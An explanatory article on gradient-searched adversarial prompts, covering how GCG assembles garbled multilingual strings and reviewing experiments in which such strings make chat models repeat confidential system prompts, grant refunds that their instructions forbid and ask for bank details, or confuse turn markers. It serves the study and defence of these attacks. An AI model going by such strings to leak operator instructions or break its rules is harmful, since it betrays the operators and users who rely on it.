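# Unreadable optimised prompts: why gradient search produces mixtures of languages, code and symbols, and how to review, filter and test them

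## What optimised nonsense prompts are

An optimised prompt is text that a search program has assembled, token by token, to make a language model produce a chosen output. A language model, the kind of program behind modern chatbots, continues text by predicting what comes next. Many optimised prompts look like nonsense, mixing scraps of words from several languages with bits of program code and stray punctuation. This can happen even when the output is ordinary. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, searched for a prompt that would draw the same responses as "Describe the star formation process." and found "Produ bundculesтикcation of stars efect".

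To measure how well the second prompt stands in for the first, they sampled 100 responses to the original instruction and calculated how much less probable those responses become when the model reads the substitute. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence: the average, over responses to the original, of log P(response | original) − log P(response | substitute). It is zero when the two prompts give identical distributions of responses. The garbled twin scored 4.4. GPT-4, an OpenAI model, read the same 100 responses and guessed at the prompt behind them; its guess, "What leads to the creation of new stars?", scored 16.3. In natural logarithms, that makes a typical response about 80 times less probable under the twin than under the instruction, and about 12 million times less probable under the readable question. (Both factors are for a whole response, not for each word of it.)

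Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, retell this example as a sign that we still don't understand something fundamental about how models process language. They may be right, but the comparison has limits. The readable prompt that produced the responses still scores best, with a KL divergence of zero. KL divergence also penalises any change of wording or length, so GPT-4's question could lead the model to give a sound account of star formation and still score badly. And the search used the model's own probabilities, which GPT-4 did not have. Over 100 instructions, the search beat GPT-4's guess 92% of the time when it started from that guess, but only 54% of the time when it started from arbitrary tokens. The example shows that a prompt can work without being readable, but leaves open whether models respond better to nonsense in general.

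### Tokens, probabilities and access

Language models read text as tokens, which can be words, parts of words, symbols or single bytes. A model's vocabulary is the fixed list of tokens it can read. The vocabulary of the Llama models, a family of open models from Meta, has 32,000 entries. Melamed and colleagues removed about 15,000 of them because they never occurred in a sample of English text. Nearly half the tokens available to a search that can use the whole vocabulary are therefore outside everyday English, and fragments like "Produ" and the Cyrillic "тик" are ordinary entries.

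A language model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, given the tokens so far. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) writes this as p(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₙ). The probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the tokens before it. The search tries to make a particular output, called the target, likely. It does this by lowering a number called the loss, which is usually the negative logarithm of the target's probability.

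Most searches in this field need white-box access, which *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) defines as complete knowledge of the model. In practice, this means having the model's weights, the numbers set during training. A program can use the weights to compute a gradient, which estimates, for each position in the prompt, how the loss would change if a different token were there. Someone who can only send text to a commercial service and read the reply cannot compute this gradient.

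That is less of a barrier than it looks, because some prompts transfer, which means they also work on models other than the one they were found on. Melamed and colleagues took 100 twins found on Vicuna, an open chat model, and sent them to other models. GPT-4 then graded each response from 1 to 3 for how well it answered the original instruction. Gemini Pro got the top grade on 75, GPT-4 on 62 and Claude 3 Haiku on 36. The test used harmless instructions and models from 2023 and 2024, so the figures don't indicate how often a hostile string would transfer to a current system.

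### Perplexity

Perplexity is a measure of how unexpected a text is to a given model. For a text of n tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(token | earlier tokens)).

Suppose "Stars form in clouds" is four tokens long and a model gives them, in order, the probabilities 0.05, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.25. The natural logarithms of these probabilities are −3.00, −2.30, −0.69 and −1.39, which add up to −7.38. Dividing by four and changing the sign gives 1.845, and exp(1.845) is about 6.3. On average, each token was about as hard to predict as a choice among six equally likely options.

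Replacing "clouds" with a token to which the model gives a probability of 0.00001 changes the last logarithm to −11.51 and the sum to −17.50. Changing this one token out of four raises the perplexity more than twelvefold, to about 80.

*Unnatural language processing* (Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni, 2023) compared handwritten and machine-made prompts on two of Meta's OPT models, using factual questions such as which continent a place belongs to. A person might write "belongs to the continent of" between the place and the blank, but on the larger model the machine-made string "Antarctica = sequelsStationrough" did better. The handwritten prompts had an average perplexity of about 600 on the smaller model and 400 on the larger, compared with 40,900 and 30,300 for the machine-made ones. A model that gave each of OPT's 50,265 tokens equal probability would have a perplexity of 50,265, so the OPT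 models predicted the machine-made prompts not much better than by blind guessing. These prompts still raised accuracy from 29.5% to 43.4% on the smaller model and from 28.8% to 46.1% on the larger.

Those averages come from very short texts, each a subject plus a template of about five tokens. Individual templates varied widely, with a 95% interval of 2,000 to 911,300 for machine-made prompts on the larger model. The averages show the size of the gap but are no use as a cut-off for a filter. Perplexity also depends on the model as well as the text, so a page of Finnish may have low perplexity under one model and very high perplexity under another.

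### Prefixes and suffixes

The star-formation twin is a complete prompt, but the search often optimises only part of the input. A prefix is an optimised string placed before other text, and a suffix is one placed after it. A prefix or suffix is adversarial if its purpose is to make the model act against the intent of the model's developer or user.

Most published work since 2023 uses suffixes, apparently mainly because it follows Zou and colleagues, who left the user's request intact and added optimised tokens after it. Placement varied more in earlier work. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) mostly put their strings in front. When they moved strings optimised for the front of a paragraph to its end, many still worked, and one string's success rate rose from 31.6% to 37.4%.

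The same methods apply to prefixes as to suffixes, because the loss, the gradient and the perplexity formula can all take tokens at any position. Prefixes also work. In *Beyond Suffixes*, Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026) tried both placements on five open chat models and found neither consistently better. Explanations of why suffixes work apply less well to prefixes. Several studies had linked the success of suffixes to attention, the weights a model uses to draw on earlier tokens when computing the next one, because the model's later layers attended heavily to the suffix. Eddoubi and colleagues found that with successful prefixes, attention in most layers stayed mainly on the request. A detector that looks for a suffix's attention pattern could therefore miss a prefix.

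### From HotFlip to GCG

The methods that led to these strings began with readable output. HotFlip, by Ebrahimi and colleagues, attacked a classifier that read news stories character by character and sorted them into four topics. It used the gradient to estimate how each possible character change would affect the loss, instead of running the classifier once for every change. Changing one letter, from "mood" to "mooP", in a sentence about the centenary of Soweto moved the classifier from "World" at 57% confidence to "Sci/Tech" at 95%. Such edits had little effect on human readers, whose median accuracy on the same sorting task fell from 87.49% to 85.71%.

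The authors kept the text readable by editing existing sentences and capping the number of changes. When they swapped whole words, they also required the new word to be close in meaning to the old one and the same part of speech. Under those rules they could produce only 41 successful examples, 2% of the reviews that the classifier had got right.

Wallace and colleagues dropped most of these restrictions in 2019. They wanted a single short string that would push a model towards a chosen answer on any input, so they had no sentence to preserve. Their search started with a filler such as "the the the" and replaced its words one after another. It produced "zoning tapping fiennes" for a program that sorted film reviews into positive and negative. Adding those three words to the start of positive reviews cut the program's accuracy from 86.2% to 29.1%. For a different model, they searched for four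 characters instead of words and found "u^{b", which cut accuracy on positive reviews from 89.1% to 51.5%. They described their strings for GPT-2, an early text generator, as "nonsensical".

Some of their strings were readable, however. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the single word "nobody" made a model label as contradictions 99.43% of the sentences that did follow. They traced this to the training data, where "nobody" appeared mostly in contradictions. A prompt counts as optimised because of how somebody found it, so it may be an English word.

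*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) used the same kind of search to study what a model had learned in training, without training it further. The method gave the model sentences with a blank to fill. To have RoBERTa, a model built for filling blanks, classify film reviews as positive or negative, the researchers put optimised words between the review and the blank. With the best string, "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally", the model classified 91.4% of the test reviews correctly, compared with 85.2% for the handwritten "this movie was". The string alone doesn't explain the gap, because the program also picked the words that would count as a positive or negative answer, while the handwritten version used just "fantastic" and "terrible". The search produced gibberish even though the researchers had nothing to hide and no filter to get past.

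Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues published in 2023, is closely related to AutoPrompt, but it considers swaps at every position in each round instead of choosing one position first. They used it on chat models trained to refuse harmful requests, which made unreadable suffixes widely known. Similar strings had been published by 2019, three years before ChatGPT came out, and several involved no adversary. This is evidence against the idea, which many readers took from the GCG work, that the garbling is a disguise.

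### Other text that looks odd

An optimised nonsense prompt need not contain any message, because the search kept its tokens for their effect on a model's probabilities. A reviewer who meets a strange input will usually be looking at something else that can be read or explained. A cipher can be turned back into a message by applying a rule. Text in a low-resource language, one with little written material for models to train on, is readable to the people who speak it. ASCII art, a picture made of keyboard characters, becomes obvious in a fixed-width font. A corrupted file was once intact, and the damage tends to have an ordinary cause such as the wrong character encoding. Ordinary code follows a grammar, and a parser will accept it.

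The script a prompt is written in is a poor guide to whether it is optimised nonsense. Geiping, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Coercing LLMs to do and reveal (almost) anything*, restricted a search to Chinese characters and got a string that made a Llama 2 chat model return a particular web address. Someone who reads no Chinese would take the string for an ordinary message, but it is gibberish to Chinese speakers, so the quickest check is to ask one. High perplexity is not conclusive either, because a cipher or a damaged file can have equally high perplexity. Harmfulness doesn't distinguish optimised prompts from ciphers, since people also use ciphers to smuggle in requests that a model would otherwise refuse, but anyone who can decode a cipher can read the request in it.

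Some borderline prompts are nonsense to people and work on a model, but were not produced by an optimiser. Melamed and colleagues recount how Giannis Daras and Alex Dimakis noticed in 2022 that garbled words in pictures made by DALL-E 2, an image generator, worked as prompts for the same system. For example, "Apoploe vesrreaitais" produced pictures of birds. Raphaël Millière pointed out that the phrase resembles the Latin names of two bird families, Apodidae and Ploceidae.

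### What people use them for

The hostile uses include jailbreaking, which means getting a model to comply with requests it should refuse. Geiping and colleagues add misdirection, as with the web address above, and extraction, where the string makes a model print its operator's confidential instructions.

Developers can run the same searches on their own models to find weaknesses and train against them. Ebrahimi and colleagues did this with their news classifier, and the extra training cut their attack's success rate from 98.16% to 69.32%. Optimised strings can also identify a model. *TRAP* (Gubri and colleagues, 2024) uses suffixes that draw a preset answer from one model. Other models give incoherent or differing replies to these suffixes, according to the survey *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026).

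AutoPrompt was originally meant to replace handwritten prompts, an idea Rakotonirina and colleagues call "somewhat obsolete", since models now respond much better to plain instructions. Researchers still make harmless optimised prompts to study the models themselves, and that work supplies most of the evidence on how the strings are put together. *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (Melamed, McCabe and Huang, 2025) gives an optimised twin for the instruction "Construct a web address for a book recommendation website." The twin begins "onas books auored A gateway URL:**" and ends in a question mark, a bracket and a full stop.

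## How the search arrives at mixed languages, code and symbols

The user gives GCG a model, a target and a starting string, often a row of exclamation marks. GCG then proposes single-token swaps, tests a sample of them and keeps the best, repeating this step hundreds or thousands of times. The details of this step and the contents of the model's vocabulary explain most of the resulting prompt's strange appearance.

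### The loss

For a target made of tokens t₁ to t_H, Zou and colleagues define the loss as the target's negative log-probability:

L(x₁, …, xₙ) = −log p(t₁, …, t_H | x₁, …, xₙ) = −Σ log p(tⱼ | x₁, …, xₙ, t₁, …, tⱼ₋₁)

Here x₁ to xₙ are all the tokens the model reads, including any that the search is not allowed to change. The loss is 0 when the target has a probability of 1, 0.69 when the probability is 0.5, and 3.91 when it is 0.02.

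In a harmless test, Geiping and colleagues searched for 256 tokens that would make Llama 2's chat model answer with one particular string of random digits. The model tends to open its replies by agreeing or refusing, so the probability of that answer is normally practically zero. The tokens they found raised it to 100%.

Melamed and colleagues search for garbled twins by trying to lower the KL divergence from the original prompt. One part of that divergence depends only on the original, so it is the same for every candidate and can be dropped. This leaves −Σ log P(dᵢ | p), where p is the candidate prompt and d₁ to dₙ are the sampled responses. It is the loss above with a hundred targets instead of one. Both losses depend on how probable the output is given the prompt, but not on how probable the prompt itself is.

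### The gradient

Gradients describe the effect of small changes, but a token can only be replaced whole. Like HotFlip and AutoPrompt, GCG works around this by representing each token as a one-hot vector, a list with one entry for every token in the vocabulary. The entry for the token in use is 1 and the rest are 0. The model multiplies this list by a table of embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens inside the model. Because the multiplication also works with fractions, the program can calculate how the loss would change if the list contained slightly more of another token.

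For slot i, the result is a gradient gᵢ with one entry per token in the vocabulary. Replacing token a with token b should change the loss by roughly gᵢ[b] − gᵢ[a]. Since gᵢ[a] is the same for every replacement, the program can rank replacements by gᵢ[b] alone, lowest first. One backward pass through the model gives the entries for all slots, which is 640,000 estimates for 20 slots and 32,000 tokens. Computing the exact changes in loss would take about as many separate runs of the model.

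These estimates can be badly wrong because they extrapolate from a tiny change to a complete replacement. *Hard Prompts Made Easy* (2023) notes that letting the vectors move freely, as in ordinary training, and rounding each one to the nearest real token at the end strongly degrades performance. Its method, PEZ, rounds repeatedly during the search instead. Zou and colleagues compared several methods at making a chat model produce an exact harmful string. PEZ never succeeded, AutoPrompt succeeded 25% of the time and GCG 88%. GCG uses the gradient only to shortlist swaps, then runs the model to measure their actual effect.

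### One step with a toy vocabulary

Suppose the search can choose from six tokens: "!", "the", "sky", "Himmel" (German for "sky"), "color" and "{". The target is "blue", the prompt has three slots, and the search starts from "! ! !". With that prompt, the model gives "blue" a probability of 0.02, so the loss is 3.91. The numbers in this example are invented.

The program computes the gradient and gets these estimates of how each swap would change the loss:

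| New token | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | −0.1 | −0.2 | +0.4 |
| sky | −0.9 | −1.2 | −1.5 |
| Himmel | −1.1 | −1.0 | −1.3 |
| color | −0.6 | −0.8 | −0.4 |
| { | −0.3 | −0.7 | −1.6 |

It shortlists the best k tokens for each slot. With k = 2, these are "Himmel" and "sky" for slots 1 and 2, and "{" and "sky" for slot 3, which makes six possible swaps. From these it draws a random batch of, say, four, and runs the model on each resulting prompt:

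| Prompt tested | Probability of "blue" | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Himmel ! ! | 0.03 | 3.51 |
| ! sky ! | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| ! Himmel ! | 0.06 | 2.81 |
| ! ! { | 0.01 | 4.61 |

The program keeps "! Himmel !" and starts the next round from it with a fresh gradient. The swap with the best estimate, "{" in slot 3, actually made things worse. Putting "sky" in slot 3 might have beaten everything in the batch, but it wasn't drawn, so another run could easily have taken a different path. The program chose a German word over an English one only because 2.81 is less than 3.00.

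Real searches work the same way with larger numbers. Rakotonirina and colleagues searched for prompts that would reproduce a model's own continuations of Wikipedia text. They shortlisted 256 tokens for each of 10 slots, tested 256 of the 2,560 possible swaps in each round, and stopped after at most 50 rounds. Geiping and colleagues tested 512 swaps a round for 500 to 3,000 rounds. The published algorithm keeps the best prompt in the batch without checking that it beats the current one, so the loss can go up.

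### What the vocabulary contributes

Filling the slots at random gives a useful baseline. Geiping and colleagues counted the tokens of several types in Llama 2's vocabulary. The last two columns below show what their counts imply for 20 slots if every token is equally likely.

| Token set | Tokens | Share of vocabulary | Average number in 20 slots | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full vocabulary | 32,000 | 100% | 20 | 100% |
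| ASCII | 25,420 | 79.4% | 15.9 | nearly 100% |
| Outside the ASCII set | 6,580 | 20.6% | 4.1 | 99.0% |
| Non-Latin | 6,090 | 19.0% | 3.8 | 98.5% |
| Non-alphabetic | 1,582 | 4.9% | 1.0 | 63.7% |
| Chinese | 700 | 2.2% | 0.4 | 35.7% |

(ASCII is the basic set of unaccented Latin letters, digits and keyboard symbols. The sets overlap, and the non-Latin set seems to include many symbols, so other scripts make up somewhat less than 19% of the vocabulary.)

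Only about one in a hundred random 20-token strings would be entirely ASCII, so a prompt with some Cyrillic and a few brackets is roughly what chance would produce. Geiping and colleagues print a random string from each set. The one from the full vocabulary, "不Иира циттфіцій Are filtersulsionNot Jersey grass", could pass for an optimised prompt, although no search produced it.

The same string also shows how non-words arise. Tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, store common fragments as well as whole words, and many fragments join the preceding text without a space. "Filtersulsion" looks like "filters" followed by the ending of a word like "propulsion". The model receives two ordinary tokens, which a person reads as one misspelled or invented word. Such words need no other explanation, because any process that picks tokens without regard to their neighbours will create them.

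Chance explains only part of the mixture. Geiping and colleagues found that some tokens, especially brackets and other punctuation, appeared repeatedly across their attacks. They classed 1,399 of the ASCII tokens as code (all brackets and dots, plus keywords such as "insert"), so a random ASCII string of 20 tokens would contain about one code token on average. Many of their optimised strings contain far more.

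Some of the foreign words also seem more relevant to the task than chance would suggest. For the instruction "Name two ways to aerate soil.", Melamed and colleagues found the twin "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno", in which "két" is Hungarian for "two". A prompt that Geiping and colleagues optimised to make a model repeat the beginning of its conversation contains "erste", German for "first", twice. Such matches are easy to find after the fact, and a few examples prove little, but they are consistent with how the search works. A multilingual vocabulary may have several tokens with similar effects on the model, and a search that compares only losses does not favour the English one.

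### Restricting the search to ASCII

Many researchers let the search use only ASCII tokens. This removes Chinese, Cyrillic and accented letters, but leaves thousands of words and word pieces from German, French and Italian, which share most of their letters with English. The random ASCII string that Geiping and colleagues print contains "Rahmenaltung", which begins with the German for "frame". After they removed code tokens as well, the random string still included the Italian "dalla". If a prompt contains fragments of German and French but no Russian, the search may have been restricted to ASCII, so a reviewer can't conclude that the model responds especially well to German.

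The usual reason for the restriction is that the tokenizer may not recover the tokens the search chose. GCG works with token numbers, but people send text to a model, and the tokenizer splits that text by its own rules. Suppose a vocabulary contains "st", "ar" and "star", and the search puts "st" and "ar" in neighbouring slots. Together they spell "star", which the tokenizer will probably read as one token. The model then receives a different prompt from the one the search tested, so the measured loss no longer applies.

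Single-byte tokens cause a similar problem. A Cyrillic letter takes two bytes in UTF-8 and most Chinese characters take three, so a byte token on its own may not correspond to any character, in which case converting it to text destroys it. Geiping and colleagues note that restricting the search to ASCII reduces the number of invalid sequences. Some remain, because ASCII tokens such as "st" and "ar" can still merge into "star" when the text is tokenized again. A stricter remedy is to convert each candidate to text and back, and discard it if the tokens change.

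Geiping and colleagues warn that some of their strings may not survive copying from the published PDF, and they refer readers to their code. If someone tries to reproduce a result by pasting a string into a chat window and it fails, the model may have become more robust, or the tokens may have changed in copying.

### No reward for fluency, and very few fluent strings

The vocabulary explains why a random string looks odd, but not why the search, which is supposed to do better than random, doesn't end up with a sensible request.

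The search produces mixed languages, code and symbols partly because the loss has no term for fluency. Rakotonirina and colleagues checked how often each pair of neighbouring tokens occurs in the Pile, the collection of text on which their main models had trained. Most pairs inside the optimised prompts never occur there, but where the last token of the prompt meets the first token of the target, the frequencies were very similar to those of natural text. The loss includes the probability of the target's first token given what precedes it, so this join is the one place in the prompt where the search gains from likely-looking text.

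Melamed and colleagues provide more direct evidence. When they added a fluency penalty, the prompts had fewer strange tokens but matched the original instruction less well.

Without the missing term, nothing stops the search from drifting into nonsense, and it drifts there because fluent strings are a tiny fraction of all possible strings. With 20 slots and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are 32,000²⁰ possible strings, or about 10⁹⁰. Suppose that about 20 tokens are plausible at each point in a fluent text. There are then 20²⁰ fluent strings, or about 10²⁶, so a string picked at random has about one chance in 10⁶⁴ of being fluent.

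This is only an illustration, since the figure of 20 plausible tokens at each point is a guess and plausibility is a matter of degree. But the conclusion hardly depends on that figure. With 200 plausible tokens at each point, there would be about 10⁴⁶ fluent strings, which is still only one in 10⁴⁴ of all possible strings of that length.

Researchers need a search because even short sequences of tokens have too many possible combinations to try them all. With Llama 2's vocabulary, three tokens allow 33 trillion. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) looked for the answers that a reward model, a program that grades chatbot replies, would score highest and lowest. The researchers could try every possible one-token answer, but they used GCG for answers of two and three tokens.

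The search selects strings for their effect, so the relevant comparison is between the numbers of fluent and nonsense strings that work. If only fluent text had the desired effect, the search would have to find fluent text, however rare it was. But even on the generous assumption that all 10²⁶ fluent strings work, they would be a minority of the working strings unless fewer than one nonsense string in 10⁶⁴ worked.

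For easy goals, nonsense works far more often than that. *Strings from the Library of Babel* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested short strings placed between a text and the model's answer in classification tasks, where a person might write "Answer:". On average, a randomly drawn string had a more than 40% chance of outperforming the handwritten one. Making a model produce one exact sentence is much harder, so the 40% figure can't be assumed to hold there. But even if the proportion of nonsense strings that work were dozens of orders of magnitude lower, most working strings would still be nonsense.

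### One swap at a time

GCG still typically produced unintelligible prompts when Melamed and colleagues started it from GPT-4's readable guesses. If the search had stayed among fluent strings, its results would have been readable, even though unreadable strings are more numerous.

A likely reason is that GCG changes one token at a time, while turning one fluent sentence into another usually takes several changes. For example, "How are stars formed?" and "How do stars form?" differ in two words. Changing only the first gives "How do stars formed?", and changing only the second gives "How are stars form?" Either way, the search has to pass through a broken sentence. Without a fluency term, it can keep that sentence whenever the loss is lower. Nothing then requires the next swap to repair the grammar, and many more of the possible swaps move the prompt further from English than back towards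 it.

Melamed and colleagues suggest trying methods that insert, delete or replace several tokens together. The idea also fits a result from Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), who found in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* that GCG struggled to optimise for low perplexity as well as the target. Another possible explanation for that result is that strings satisfying both demands are rare, whatever the search method.

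A better test is to generate prompts without swapping single tokens and see whether they are still nonsense. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2022) did this in *RLPrompt*, though for a different purpose. They added a small trainable network to a compact language model and had it write each prompt from left to right, one token at a time. A second model then used the prompt to do a task, such as sorting reviews into positive and negative, and the score on that task was the reward for training the network. The prompts were still often "ungrammatical gibberish", even though a system built on a language model wrote them and never had to pass through broken sentences by editing an existing string.

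A search can therefore produce nonsense without single swaps. They probably make it harder for GCG to return to fluent text once it has left it, but replacing them wouldn't be enough to make the output readable. Like GCG's loss, the reward in this experiment depended on what the prompted model did, not on whether the prompt was readable.

### Slots that have to hold something

GCG also can't shorten its string. If six tokens are enough and there are ten slots, it must still fill the other four, and it can use any tokens that don't make the result worse. Rakotonirina and colleagues chose ten slots after finding that more only added useless tokens and fewer were usually not enough to reach the target.

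Padding accounts for some of the symbols but not most of them. In their prompts, 28.4% of the tokens were digits, punctuation, pieces of code or non-ASCII characters, and the share was still 24.1% after they deleted every token the prompts could do without. Very short prompts have little room for padding, yet they are no easier to read. Deng and colleagues used only two or five tokens, and the film-review string "zoning tapping fiennes" from 2019 has three words.

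### Whether the gradient is to blame

The gradient itself may lead to these strings, because it gives the search access to the model's internals, where human language might not matter. If so, searches that don't use gradients should produce more readable prompts.

Deng and colleagues' method is one counterexample. It used gradients to train its own small network, but treated the prompted model as a black box, using only that model's output.

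Lu and colleagues went further and used no guidance at all. They generated 160 strings, scored each on 64 labelled examples, and kept the one with the highest accuracy. Their study is useful here because they varied the source of the strings while keeping the selection method the same. One version drew tokens at random from the vocabulary. Another sampled text from a language model that had been given no information about the task, which produced natural phrases with no clear relevance to it. Across nine classification tasks and eight models, the random tokens improved on the handwritten "Answer:" by 10% in relative terms and the natural phrases by 12%. The researchers reported a direct difference of 0.5% between the two.

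For GPT-2 Large, one of the models tested, average accuracy was 50.5% with "Answer:", 62.3% with the best random tokens and 62.8% with the best natural phrases. Unselected random strings averaged only 46.9%, so the improvement came from trying many strings and keeping the best. The readability of the selected string depended almost entirely on the candidates supplied.

*Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search* (2023) uses no numerical gradient, despite its title. A language model writes a criticism of the current prompt, then rewrites the prompt to address it, and the program keeps the versions that score best. The final prompt is coherent text because a language model writes every candidate that way.

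Search without the prompted model's gradients can therefore produce either nonsense or plain English. GCG produces nonsense mainly because it draws candidates from the whole token list and scores them only on how well they produce the target. Melamed and colleagues still used gradients but got more readable prompts by adding a fluency penalty, which supports this explanation.

The gradient may still affect which kind of nonsense the search produces. Each entry gᵢ[b] is the dot product of token b's embedding with a single vector for that slot, so a token with an unusually large embedding can get an extreme score and a place on the shortlist. This might help explain why certain odd tokens recur, including the glitch tokens that Geiping and colleagues noticed, but the exact test should remove tokens that score well and don't help. Testing this explanation would require running searches with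 and without the gradient on the same target, vocabulary and number of slots, and comparing the tokens they chose.

Someone tracing the origin of a strange prompt can infer little from its appearance about how much access its author had to the model. People who can only send text to a model and look at the output can still produce unreadable strings, and an automated search may have produced a prompt in good English.

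## Testing whether the code, foreign words and symbols are needed

The most direct way to test whether brackets, program code or Russian words are needed is to forbid them and run the search again. Geiping and colleagues did this with GCG on the smallest Llama 2 chat model, which has seven billion weights. GCG could still find working strings when any one of these was forbidden, although symbols seem to help with some tasks and words with others.

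### The restricted searches

The main task was to make the model repeat its system prompt, the instructions that a chatbot's operator places before the user's message. The researchers made this harder by adding an order never to reveal those instructions. During the search they scored candidates on batches of 16 system prompts, and the target was whichever system prompt the model had just read. A string therefore had to make the model copy any instructions it was given, and couldn't succeed by making one fixed text likely. The researchers then tested the finished strings on system prompts kept out of the search.

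For each string, they sampled 50 replies and measured how much of the target instructions each reply reproduced. Their attack success rate is the average of these fractions, so a score of 70% could mean that 35 replies reproduced all of the instructions and 15 reproduced none, or that every reply reproduced 70% of them.

They also used restricted token sets on other tasks, including making a car dealer's chatbot grant a refund, ending the conversation immediately and producing a preset number. The strings they printed scored as follows:

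| Tokens allowed | Repeat the instructions | Grant a refund | End the conversation | Produce the number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASCII | 69.13%, 72.87% | 90.51% to 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Non-alphabetic | 80.24% | 9.75% | 100% | 100% |
| Non-Latin | 82.34% | – | 100% | 100% |
| Chinese | 63.33% | – | – | – |
| Words | below ASCII | 100% | 100% | – |
| Single characters | – | – | 73%, 100% | 31.05% |

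The non-alphabetic and Chinese rows are the most informative for the repetition task. The non-alphabetic set has no letters and so excludes words in any language, while the Chinese set excludes brackets, punctuation and programming keywords. Strings from both sets made the model repeat most of its instructions. The sets share no kind of token, so no single kind is necessary for this task.

The non-Latin result is harder to interpret because that set still includes brackets and other symbols. The string that scored 82.34% begins with Cyrillic words and then turns into punctuation, so its score doesn't show how well foreign words work on their own.

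There is some evidence that code tokens are useful but not necessary. When Geiping and colleagues removed them from the ASCII set, which shrank it by only about 5.5%, the repetition task became harder but not impossible. A shortage of tokens probably doesn't explain this, since the non-alphabetic set is about a sixteenth the size of the ASCII set and its string did better. Brackets, dots and programming keywords apparently help the search out of proportion to their number, at least on this task.

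The smaller differences between sets deserve less weight, because each percentage comes from one string found by one search with random steps. Geiping and colleagues also print a string for the repetition task that scored 90.40%, well above everything in the table, so two searches for the same behaviour can differ by ten points. The ASCII set includes the ordinary brackets and punctuation marks, so a perfect search over it could also have returned a string of symbols. Its lower score despite having more options suggests that the search missed better strings. Each score therefore depends on both the set and how well GCG searched it.

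### Why the refund task came out differently

In the refund task, the chatbot's instructions said that all sales were final and forbade refunds whatever the complaint. The target was a reply that began "Yes, of course, I'll gladly offer you a complete refund" and then asked for the customer's bank details. ASCII strings produced this reply almost every time, while a string of symbols produced it 9.75% of the time.

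A plausible explanation is that the two tasks require different information. To repeat its instructions, the model only needs to copy text already in the conversation. The wording of the refund offer appears nowhere in the conversation, so the string has to supply it somehow. The successful ASCII strings contain altered pieces of the target, such as "ofcourse" and "bankDetails", which a string without letters can't include.

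But symbols can sometimes specify an unrelated output. A non-alphabetic string produced the preset random number every time. That task may have been easier because the ASCII version used 256 optimised tokens, compared with 64 in the main refund example. Geiping and colleagues also found that longer targets generally need longer strings. Separating the two explanations would require repeating the refund search with only symbols, at several lengths.

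Brackets are not needed to get a refund, since a string of words with no punctuation scored 100%. The model can therefore be pushed into breaking a direct instruction without anything that looks like a line of code. However, the string is much longer than the ASCII strings printed beside it. It also includes Polish, Spanish and German words, so it doesn't show that English alone would be enough.

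### What the fragments seem to do

Geiping and colleagues read the finished strings and grouped the recurring features by what they might do to the model. Many strings imitate code, for example by including "\newcommand", which defines a new command in the typesetting language LaTeX. The researchers suggest that models treat code as a separate domain with its own rules. A model predicting the output of a program may be less influenced by its training on how to answer people.

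Other strings seem to make the model misidentify who is speaking. A chat model receives the operator's instructions, the user's message and its own reply as one continuous text, with special markers between the parts. Some of the optimised strings contain lookalikes of those markers. Others open brackets or quotation marks and never close them, which makes the model more likely to continue the message than to answer it. In many cases the model produced the target output, closed the brackets and then behaved normally again.

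This is the best supported reading, because the closing brackets are visible in the replies. This doesn't prove the reading, though, because language models tend to close open brackets in any text and would probably do so even if the open brackets had played no part in producing the target.

The case that switching languages helps an attack is weaker. Geiping and colleagues compare the foreign words with a known jailbreak, in which people translate a request into a language that the model's safety training barely covered. That jailbreak works with low-resource languages, but the foreign words in optimised strings are mostly German, Russian and Chinese, which have plenty of training text. These words could appear because the vocabulary contains many languages and the loss doesn't favour English, even if changing language has no special effect.

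Some strings contain words for the task, such as "write repeatedly" or "respond Yes", and these can be in any language. The Chinese string for the repetition task includes 原文 ("original text") and 前消息 ("previous message"), and the non-Latin one includes the Russian for "above". Removing English doesn't remove direct instructions, which helps explain why these two strings score highly.

Geiping and colleagues also suggest that the refund strings appeal to authority, because they contain phrases such as "Caroline asks" and "Ulrich speak offer". But names are also common in strings for tasks where persuasion makes little sense. The words-only string that ends the conversation contains "Ulrich" again, along with "Laurent", "Daniel" and "Leopold". In that string, at least, the names are more likely to be ordinary vocabulary entries than appeals to authority.

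All these explanations were proposed after the strings had been found. A reader with enough fragments to choose from can find some that fit almost any theory, and those fragments may still have no effect. Geiping and colleagues offer their categories as a description of the strings they found, and "see no evidence that they are necessary".

### Tokens that keep coming back

Geiping and colleagues counted how often each token appeared over all their runs. For the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, common tokens included brackets, other punctuation and a piece of the marker that separates the user's turns from the model's. Another was "cdnjs", the name of a service that hosts code for web pages, which often came at the end of a string. Some odd long tokens also stood out, such as "Mediabestanden", "oreferrer", "springframework", "WorldCat" and "Webachiv".

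The count is good evidence that the tokens don't appear purely by chance, but weaker evidence about what each token does, because it pools runs with different goals and different token sets. A search restricted to non-alphabetic tokens has to use punctuation, so including such runs raises the total for brackets whether or not brackets are effective. A fairer comparison would use only searches over the full vocabulary and compare each token's frequency with its frequency in random strings.

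This objection does not apply to the odd long tokens, since no restriction forced the search to use them. Geiping and colleagues identify them as glitch tokens, vocabulary entries that were rare in a model's training text and can make the model behave strangely.

### Where glitch tokens come from

*SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* (Rumbelow and Watkins, 2023) described a set of tokens, including the one in its title, that produced bizarre replies in GPT-2 and GPT-3, some of which insulted Watkins. Many of these tokens also made GPT-3 give varying answers at temperature 0, which should always select the most probable token. By 14 February 2023, OpenAI appeared to have fixed the problem in ChatGPT.

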